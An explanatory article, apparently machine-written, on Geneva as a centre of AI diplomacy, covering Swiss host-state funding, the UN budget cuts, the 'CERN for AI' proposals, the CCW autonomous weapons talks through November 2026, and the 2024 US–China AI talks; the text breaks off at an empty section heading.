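# Geneva as a centre of AI diplomacy, arms control and standards

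## The institutions in Geneva and how Switzerland hosts them

Geneva, in the far west of Switzerland, is the UN's main seat in Europe. Much of the world's multilateral diplomacy (negotiation among many governments at once) takes place there or in New York. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of that work. Governments meet in the city to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN agencies headquartered there write technical standards and guidance on AI. In July 2026 the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance met there for the first time, and a global AI summit will follow in 2027.

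"International Geneva" is the usual name for the UN offices, agencies, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in and around the city. Fondation pour Genève's *Geneva, an international role* (2026), a booklet for teachers, lists 42 international organisations, more than 490 NGOs and 186 permanent missions, which are countries' standing diplomatic offices to the UN and the other organisations. The Swiss foreign ministry (the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, or FDFA) counts 45 international organisations because it includes the whole Lake Geneva region. The FDFA's *Facts and figures about International Geneva* also gives totals for the region of about 750 NGOs, about 33,000 international civil servants, diplomats and civil-society representatives, and more than 6,000 conferences a year. Because sources count differently, comparing their totals is not a reliable way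 to measure growth or decline.

### Venue, secretariat and member states

News reports that "Geneva" has agreed to or rejected something treat a building, a staff and a group of governments as one thing. The building is usually the Palais des Nations, built in the 1930s for the League of Nations and now home to the UN Office at Geneva. The Office supplies meeting rooms, interpreters, translators and security. Its director-general, Tatiana Valovaya, describes "providing a space for multilateral discussion and cooperation" as one of its core mandates in the *Public Announcement from the United Nations Office at Geneva*.

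A secretariat is the staff of international civil servants who serve a particular body. They prepare papers, keep the record and advise the chair. This gives them some influence over what is discussed, but only member states vote, through diplomats who act on instructions from their capitals. For the UN's own budget, for example, the Secretary-General makes a proposal, an advisory committee recommends changes, and member states decide in the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, according to ISHR, a Geneva NGO that follows the UN's human rights bodies. Member states therefore decide in New York, where the Fifth Committee sits, how many people work in the UN human rights office in Geneva.

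The institutions also differ in how they make decisions. The 47-member Human Rights Council votes by simple majority, so it can adopt a text even if some members object. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participating state objects.

In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament, which meets in the Palais and decides by consensus, had nearly finished a treaty banning nuclear test explosions when India alone blocked it. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where states adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Governments impatient with consensus like this precedent. Those that defend consensus answer that a treaty is worth little without the states whose conduct it is meant to change. The test ban also gives them some support, because it cannot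 enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States, China and India have not.

The episode also shows that a state can adopt a text without being bound by it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations (decisions on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, are the main exception), and a technical standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Non-binding texts can still help lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted as a recommendation in 1948, and two binding covenants followed, though only in 1966. Many other declarations are never followed by a treaty.

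### What Switzerland provides as host state

A host state is the country where an international organisation is based. Switzerland hosts organisations mainly through headquarters agreements, which are contracts between the Federal Council (the Swiss government) and each organisation. The UN's agreement dates from 1946, and newer ones are based on the Host State Act of 2007. Such an agreement typically keeps Swiss police out of the premises unless the organisation consents, shields the organisation from lawsuits in Swiss courts and exempts it from taxes. These terms are meant to prevent the host state from gaining leverage over the organisation.

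New bodies still take this route. In December 2025 the Federal Council approved an agreement with IFFEd, an education-finance partnership founded in Geneva two years earlier. The agreement gave IFFEd privileges and the status of an international institution, according to Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland grants international institution status to IFFEd under the Host State Act*. An AI organisation that wanted a seat in Geneva would presumably need a similar agreement.

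Switzerland also offers neutrality as a host. Fondation pour Genève points to the Swiss-hosted summits between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985 and Biden and Putin in 2021, but also notes that Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022. The host's duty to admit delegates therefore matters more than its reputation for neutrality alone, because the duty covers governments with which Switzerland is at odds.

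A foundation known by its French initials, FIPOI, builds and manages property for international organisations, largely with cheap public loans. For the new headquarters of the International Organization for Migration, for example, Immo-Invest's *Parliament approves new IOM headquarters in Geneva* reports an interest-free federal loan of CHF 44.7 million, repayable over 50 years, with another CHF 21.6 million from the canton. Together these cover about two thirds of the cost.

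In 2025, when organisations were short of money and some were considering a move abroad, the federal government, the canton and the city all increased this support. The Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025) set out a package of CHF 269 million on 20 June. The table shows its parts and the local contributions.

| Who pays | Amount | Purpose |
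|---|---|---|
| Confederation | CHF 21.5 million | Urgent support for organisations in 2025 |
| Confederation | CHF 130.4 million (request to parliament) | Host state policy, 2026–2029, including urgent support in 2026 |
| Confederation | CHF 38.7 million | Pause in loan repayments, 2025 and 2026 |
| Confederation | CHF 78 million | Interest-free loan to FIPOI to renovate a third of its property |
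| Canton and Hans Wilsdorf Foundation | CHF 50 million | Foundation to help organisations adapt, over five years |
| Canton | CHF 10 million | NGOs |
| City | CHF 2 million | Contribution to the federal and cantonal efforts |

The headline figure slightly overstates the support, because about CHF 117 million of it, or 43%, consists of a loan and postponed repayments, which should eventually be paid back. In December 2025, parliament set a spending ceiling of CHF 122.6 million for 2026–2029, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*, compared with the 130.4 million the government announced in June. In its proposal to parliament, the Swiss Federal Council reserved the loan relief for organisations that apply for it and make firm commitments to Geneva.

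The FDFA spent about CHF 2 billion on International Geneva over the four years to 2025. In return, the Swiss Federal Council estimates, the cluster adds CHF 4 billion to Swiss GDP. It also gives a country of nine million people regular access to the world's foreign ministers.

Support for Geneva nonetheless competes with other federal spending. Swissinfo's *Swiss lawmakers want international cooperation spending freeze* reports that the Senate voted 25 to 18 to hold spending on international cooperation flat until 2030. This would save CHF 508 million over 2027–2029, several times the host state credit. The money goes to aid and cooperation in general, but some Geneva organisations partly depend on such funding, so the freeze may offset some of the support Switzerland gives them as host state.

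### Federal AI policy and the canton's part

AI entered Swiss host policy through digital policy. The government's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024* aimed to make Geneva a centre for digital governance. The June 2025 package went further by making the governance of new technologies one of four priority fields, alongside host state functions, buildings and partnerships. It presented Geneva as a future "innovation hub" for governing AI and quantum computing, but announced no separate funding for this goal. Switzerland has been cautious about regulating AI at home. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change Swiss law where the convention requires it, rather than adopt a general AI statute like the EU's. The 2027 summit fits the hosting strategy better than any regulatory one. *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027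 in Geneva*, published by digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, describes the summit as a chance to present the country as a "modern digital host state".

The Confederation is responsible for foreign policy, so the canton of Geneva relies on funding, services and lobbying. The canton says its Directorate of International Affairs has a budget of more than CHF 20 million a year. After the United States froze aid in early 2025, the canton passed an emergency law within weeks to protect jobs in NGOs.

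The canton's larger step was to set up the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva with the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, the private owner of Rolex. The Geneva Grand Council's *Projet de loi accordant une subvention monétaire de 25 millions de francs* (2025), the bill for the canton's half of the money, limits the new foundation's life to five years. The foundation may finance reorganisations that the organisations have chosen, new models of international cooperation, and efforts to keep International Geneva open to all countries. A board decides on each project after hearing seven outside experts, and the FDFA may comment. The canton's parliament passed the grant on 20 June 2025, the day the federal package came out.

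The bill sets out the canton's concerns about competition and cost. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Qatar now host peace talks, and France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates compete for new organisations and conferences. Geneva was the fourth most expensive city in the world for expatriates in 2024, and the strong franc reduces the value of donations in dollars or euros. A subsidy can only partly offset these disadvantages.

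### Budget cuts in 2025 and 2026

International Geneva's financial problems began before the American cuts. In 2023 only 142 member states paid their UN dues in full, and UN Geneva has operated under savings measures since. According to the Geneva Grand Council, the United States supplied 26.3% of the funding of International Geneva's main organisations between 2000 and 2020, and more recently about 30%. In 2025, when the United States froze funding and announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, no other donor could make up the shortfall.

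The General Assembly then approved a regular UN budget of USD 3.45 billion for 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, this is USD 270 million (about 7%) less than in 2025, with almost 19% fewer posts. The advisory committee recommended cutting 117 posts at the UN human rights office in Geneva, 16.7% of the office's total, and ISHR reports that states endorsed the reduction. According to Swissinfo, the office hoped for USD 624.3 million in 2026, including voluntary contributions, which is 16% less than its budget a year earlier.

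Employment in Geneva's international organisations fell from 25,696 in 2024 to a little under 23,000 by September 2026, according to FDFA figures reported in La Télé's *Genève internationale* (2026). The ministry had feared a larger loss. The figures cover 29 organisations but exclude NGOs and posts that Geneva agencies cut in other countries, so they understate the total loss. Even so, three more states opened missions in Geneva over the same period, so governments evidently still want a presence there.

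The worst of the cuts may be over for the UN itself. Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an official said the UN planned no further cuts or layoffs for the time being. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, about 300 current and retired employees protested inside the headquarters in November 2026. La Télé's *Mobilisation des employés de l'OIT à Genève face aux coupes de postes* (2026) reports a plan to abolish 86 occupied posts and 180 vacant ones in 2026–2027, and the staff union counts nearly 600 departures since 2025. Governments expect the ILO and the UN human rights office, among other bodies, to advise them on AI. A secretariat with fewer staff can still host meetings, but it has less time to study new subjects beforehand.

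### Where small missions get expertise

Most missions have few staff. The FDFA counts about 4,000 staff for more than 175 states, an average of about 23 each, and a typical mission must be smaller than that because the United States and China keep large ones. Its diplomats follow trade, health, refugees, human rights and disarmament. Few missions can spare anyone to work on AI full time, let alone someone who could judge a larger country's technical claims. They rely on their capitals, the secretariats, specialist bodies such as the UN's disarmament research institute and the Red Cross, and local organisations that brief and train diplomats.

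The oldest of these is the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), founded in 1995, which trains officials and officers and hosts discreet meetings. Swissinfo's *Switzerland proposes financial support for foreign policy agencies* describes it as an independent foundation, but its independence is limited. According to the FDFA's *The Geneva Centres* (2026), the ministry gives "strategic guidance" to the GCSP and its two sister centres, for demining and for security sector governance, and parliament sets their federal credit every four years. The three received CHF 130 million for 2024–2027. For 2028–2031 the government plans CHF 122.3 million, or CHF 7.4 million less, as Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral coupe dans la Genève internationale* (2026) reported in November. On AI, the GCSP's Polymath Initiative prepares scientists to work with policymakers. The repeated renewal of the centre's credit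 suggests that Swiss politicians value it, but does not show that its alumni negotiate any differently.

DiploFoundation is a training body that Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002. It also runs the Geneva Internet Platform, which the Swiss authorities started in 2014 and support financially, to help missions follow digital policy. Diplo teaches an online course on AI governance, but the Platform's Digital Watch site is probably more useful day to day for an overstretched diplomat. Before the Global Dialogue of July 2026, for example, the site had a page with the dates, the four themes, the registration deadline and the rule that individuals could not attend in a personal capacity. A mission of six people can learn from such a page in minutes what it would otherwise have to piece together from UN documents. It is hard to tell whether this changes what the mission argues for.

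The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, founded in 2021, is smaller, is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and focuses more narrowly on the risks from the most advanced AI. It briefs diplomats and comments on draft texts, including that of the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In the compact, UN members committed themselves to a scientific panel on AI and to the Global Dialogue, both of which now exist. A UN advisory body and many governments had also pressed for them, so the institute's own influence on the outcome cannot be isolated. Its donors come largely from circles already worried about advanced AI, which is relevant when diplomats weigh its briefings but is not a reason to dismiss them.

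The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) has produced the most tangible result, the Open Quantum Institute, which opened at CERN in 2024 to give more countries access to quantum computers. The federal government, the canton and the city created GESDA as a foundation in 2019, and it draws on public and private money. Its *Science Breakthrough Radar* collects researchers' expectations for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, with advanced AI among the main topics. GESDA has shown that it can turn a forecast into an institution, but this would be harder for AI than for quantum computing, where commercial stakes were still low.

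### The proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, straddles the French border on the edge of Geneva. Twelve governments founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the necessary machines alone, and by 2025 it had 25 member states. Together they contribute a little over CHF 1 billion a year, each roughly in proportion to its national income, and they share the accelerators and staff. Each member has one vote in the governing Council, which decides most questions by simple majority but tries to get close to unanimity. The founding convention bars CERN from "work for military requirements" and obliges it to make its results generally available.

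Many people want to copy CERN for AI, but with different aims. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, has argued since 2018 for a shared research centre to keep Europe's scientists from leaving for American companies. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared CERN to a plan to co-finance very large computing centres, open to companies as well as researchers. Switzerland's version, the International Computation and AI Network, shares existing supercomputers with researchers in poorer countries. The Swiss foreign ministry launched it in January 2024 with the federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne.

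Some proposals for international AI institutions focus on safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, that would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study AI safety. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

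Commercial secrecy is an obvious obstacle to a shared AI laboratory. Physicists lost nothing by publishing their work on the Higgs boson, because they had no product to sell. The most capable AI models belong to companies that guard their methods and pay salaries no public laboratory can match. Ho and colleagues recognised that these companies might refuse access to their models, and that a separate project might draw safety researchers away from the developers of the most advanced systems. The laboratory could sensibly limit itself to work that companies have little reason to hide, such as safety tests, but it would still depend on them for the models it tests.

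Military use is the more serious problem with taking the CERN analogy literally. CERN can exclude weapons work because a particle collider has no direct military purpose. A general AI model can help write software, analyse intelligence or plan an attack, and nobody can recall it after publication. Supporters propose tight security and graded access, so that members would see sensitive results only under strict conditions. This might work, but it would give up the openness that made CERN attractive to imitate, and governments would have to agree on whom to trust. CERN has faced the same question, and its Council ended cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

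Another concern is the concentration of computing power. A single laboratory with the world's best machines would give great power to whoever controlled it, and MAGIC would by design have no rival to correct its mistakes. Defenders respond that a few companies already hold much of this power, and that a council of states would at least have to answer to governments. This reply is stronger for a purely European research centre, which would add a competitor, than for MAGIC, which would need the consent of the United States and China and a way to detect secret projects elsewhere, neither of which CERN's founders needed. The Swiss network avoids the problem by leaving the computers in several countries under separate owners, but as a result it will not build anything at the frontier.

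## How the autonomous weapons talks work and what they have produced

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. UN documents call the lethal kind LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The talks have produced an agreed description of these weapons and a list of precautions for using them, but no new binding rules. In November 2026, the parties gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

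### From a mandate to a protocol

The CCW is a framework that restricts little by itself. States attach protocols on particular weapons to it, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often point to the one on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such weapons. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

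A new protocol starts with a mandate, the agreed text that sets out what a body may do and by when. The parties can adopt one at their yearly meeting or at a review conference, held about every five years. The yearly meeting can be a formality, and in 2025 it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then works under the mandate and submits a report. The parties can then issue a further mandate to negotiate a protocol and adopt the result, after which each government decides whether to ratify it. The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has consented. Every step before ratification requires consensus, so one government can stop the process at the mandate, the report or the final text.

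The GGE consists of national delegations, and any party to the treaty may take part. States outside the treaty, the Red Cross and NGOs attend as observers, who can speak and submit papers but cannot block a decision. The chair also consults the observers between sessions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one such meeting, held online in January 2026.

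### From the Heyns report to the 2023 mandate

The subject reached the UN as a human rights issue. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the Human Rights Council's expert on unlawful killings, asked all states to suspend the testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on international rules. Heyns doubted that machines could tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and asked who would answer for their mistakes. He also thought that perhaps machines should not make life-and-death decisions even if they performed well. States did not agree to a moratorium, but later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject.

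Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the GGE. The group first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. They are not legally binding and do not specify how much control a human must have.

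In 2021 the GGE failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. Many governments still wanted the conference to open negotiations, but others, including Russia and the United States, did not. According to the United Nations record, the conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

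Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech that appears in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so governments that wanted opposite things could work on the same document, and they did so for 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

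### The rolling text and the report of September 2026

In den Bosch introduced a working draft, called the "rolling text", in 2024 and revised it as the sessions went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 version, from before the group's last two sessions. It describes a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a single system that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a person has described the targets in advance, for instance by setting it to attack any radar of a certain type. It also counts if a commander can use it without killing anyone. The definition is broad enough to cover some air-defence systems that navies have used for decades, but the drafters left room to exclude certain systems later.

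The draft would prohibit attacks on civilians and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. All of this is already illegal with any weapon. The clause closest to a new rule would have banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, giving military lawyers a specific reason to reject a system that behaves unpredictably.

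The draft lists precautions for lawful systems. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. They should prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. They should also use it only against military objects within a defined area. A strict reading of this last precaution would rule out autonomous attacks on people, including soldiers. But because the list uses "should" throughout, its precautions would remain recommendations even if the text became a treaty.

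The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the "meaningful human control" preferred by the Red Cross and campaigners and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy. The practical argument for this wording is that a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile and may have to let the system fire by itself, whereas someone can supervise a drone that circles over a town for an hour. The weakness of the wording is that the weapon's user decides what the context requires.

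The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The definition had become narrower. According to 日本時事新聞, it excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide the specific target and the time. It would therefore exclude a system in which an officer approves each target that software suggests, however quickly the officer approves it. Under the report, states should make deactivation possible, but now only where feasible. The group kept the limits on targets, duration and area, and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons, although the Red Cross wrote in a working paper that the ban had broad support.

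Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. At a preparatory meeting the week after the group agreed the report, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, while In den Bosch called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia, China and the United States could each have blocked the report and did not, so later talks at least have a common starting point. But the group reached agreement partly by removing the provisions most likely to constrain anyone.

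### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse these elements and decide on the group's future work. The conference endorsed them, but delegates disagreed over the next mandate. They already had several proposals when they met on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoeni. The table compares these proposals with the decision, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

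| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states led by neither bloc of military powers | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
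| Decision of 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, rather than hold another round of discussions first. Peru, which was due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had to find wording that everyone could accept.

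The United States replied that governments can update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had taken a similar position in September, arguing that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

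Russia held up the conference on its first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. To get around the Russian veto, they continued informally, Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR.

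*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account shows his support for one. He writes that at the start of the week a clear majority supported a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework.

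Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave way step by step. They offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the draft still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m. the wording had become "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

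European governments had contributed to this retreat. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc. Yet both had joined 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Two EU diplomats told Politico that, besides Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel opposed binding rules.

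Other reports support the beginning and end of Løvold's account. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that already put off binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The Guardian quoted the final phrase "to elaborate by consensus", as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) notes. Løvold is the only source for the steps between midnight and 3.30.

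Under the final document, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) must write a text that specifies how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and how states should implement it, and must consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the text and say whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will brief the annual meeting on 10–12 November.

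Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandates support some of her optimism. Delegates have had a mandate to "elaborate" since 2021, but its scope has grown from "possible measures" to a whole instrument, and drafting an instrument by consensus is in practice negotiating it. However, opponents of a treaty have still not accepted one as the goal, and they can refuse again in 2028.

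### The Red Cross, UNIDIR and the campaigners

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has its headquarters opposite the Palais des Nations. Governments have long given it a role in developing international humanitarian law, so its proposals have more influence than those of most observers. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would allow only targets that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require a human who can supervise them and intervene.

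The ban on targeting people is the more contested of the two. A soldier who is surrendering or wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor may not detect the change. Opponents of the ban answer that machines may eventually judge such situations better than frightened soldiers. They may be right, but nobody can test this reliably before a war, and the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide whether to attack a person. After the conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate but was somewhat encouraged by the large majority in favour.

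Researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which works inside the Palais, have compared states' proposals and run table-top exercises in which officials work out what human control would mean in a particular attack. In March 2025 the institute also brought diplomats, officers and companies to Geneva for a conference on AI, security and ethics. It does not campaign for or against a treaty. Its work helps missions that have no weapons specialist, though it would be hard to trace any sentence of the September report to that work.

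Some of UNIDIR's work concerns military AI more broadly, such as software that recommends targets or plans supplies, which the GGE does not cover. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on that subject in December 2024, and a later one called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The exchanges let governments compare policies but have no mandate to write rules.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that began campaigning in 2013, uses petitions, lobbies politicians and runs a youth network. It also appeals to delegates directly. During the March 2026 session, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at which the campaign urged states to act on a decade of discussion.

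Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, tracks governments' positions through their statements. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recalls that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the count had passed 70. Halfway through the review conference, the campaign published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

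That figure is a campaign's tally of declared support, not a vote. It is plausible, since Reuters independently put the number at about 100. But support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly text that urged negotiations. Only 50 joined the Irish-led call for a strict mandate, and Løvold counts about a dozen that back the one-year deadline.

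### Consensus or a separate treaty

The General Assembly has taken up the subject every year since 2023. Its first resolution led the United Nations to publish a collection of governments' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, which had supported the equivalent resolution in 2024, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

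Defenders of the CCW point out that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty without them would mainly bind countries that were never likely to build these weapons in large numbers. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument about Japan, which under such a treaty would accept limits that did not cover its neighbours' arsenals. Japan's government took a similar view in 2024, when it asked for "effective rules" that included the countries with the most advanced technology.

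This argument overlooks that protocols bind only the states that join them. Russia could have let others negotiate one and stayed out. It blocked the talks instead, presumably because a treaty also affects countries outside it once allies, arms buyers and the public begin to regard a weapon as illegitimate. The veto thus gives the military powers more protection than they need to avoid unwanted legal duties. In return, they have so far accepted little beyond their existing legal obligations.

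Governments have moved negotiations out of the CCW for this reason before. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere, and they signed it in Ottawa the following year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and that treaty was ready by 2008. The largest military powers joined neither treaty, yet trade in anti-personnel mines fell sharply and many states outside the landmine treaty stopped using them. The treaties have less influence when a country feels threatened. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty.

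Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can recognise a landmine and count a stockpile, but whether a drone attacks by itself may depend on a software setting that its owner can change overnight. Armies also expect more military benefit from autonomy than they ever did from mines.

The October resolution asked governments to negotiate inside the CCW, so the vote does not show that 163 of them would follow Canada's example. But the November conference strengthened the case for negotiating elsewhere, because Russia rejected the word "negotiate" even after treaty supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result. States could also do both, with the GGE agreeing on testing, training and legal reviews while willing governments draft prohibitions outside the CCW. Small missions would struggle to follow two sets of talks, and the outside talks would need a government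 willing to lead them and pay most of the cost, as Canada and Norway were.

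## AI talks and summits held in Geneva

AI meetings in Geneva include closed talks between two governments and open meetings run by the UN. Unlike the weapons talks, most do not involve negotiating rules. In June 2027 the city will also host a summit in a series whose host government changes each time. The table compares these events.

| Meeting | Who is invited | Who sets the agenda | Resulting document | What follows |
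|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks, May 2024 | Officials of the two governments | The two governments | Two separate statements | Another round only if both want one |
| AI for Good, since 2017 | Anyone who registers | International Telecommunication Union | Reports and chairs' statements | Another summit the next year |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All UN members, and organisations that register | General Assembly and two co-chairs | Co-chairs' summary | Second session in New York, May 2027 |
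| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | Governments, companies and others the host chooses | Swiss government | Usually a declaration that governments may sign | The next host decides |

None of these documents is legally binding.

### The US–China talks of May 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met privately in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither government's account mentions a role for the UN or Switzerland, so Geneva seems to have been little more than a convenient meeting place in a third country.

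Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led officials from four other government bodies, including the internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed its defence ministry, although military AI was among the main reasons for the talks.

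The two governments issued no joint text. The White House released a short statement. China's foreign ministry posted its own account on social media, and Geopolitechs published a translation.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy before people can benefit from it | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
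| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Global rules | Continue building global consensus on safe AI | The UN should play the leading role |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed |

American officials did not explain publicly what misuse they meant. The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) connects it to American export controls on advanced chips and to Biden's August 2023 order restricting investment in Chinese AI. The article also points out that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. The two governments thus disagreed about where to discuss AI as well as about each other's conduct.

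China and the United States had both kept expectations low for the talks. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes the delegates as mid-level officials and the meeting as valuable mainly for the precedent it set. It suggests that the next round should take up human control over nuclear weapons, and warns that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

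Biden and Xi took up the nuclear question themselves in Lima in November 2024, and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting may have helped prepare this agreement, though neither account shows that the delegates discussed the issue. The experts held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025, and the channel lapsed.

### Its successor in 2026

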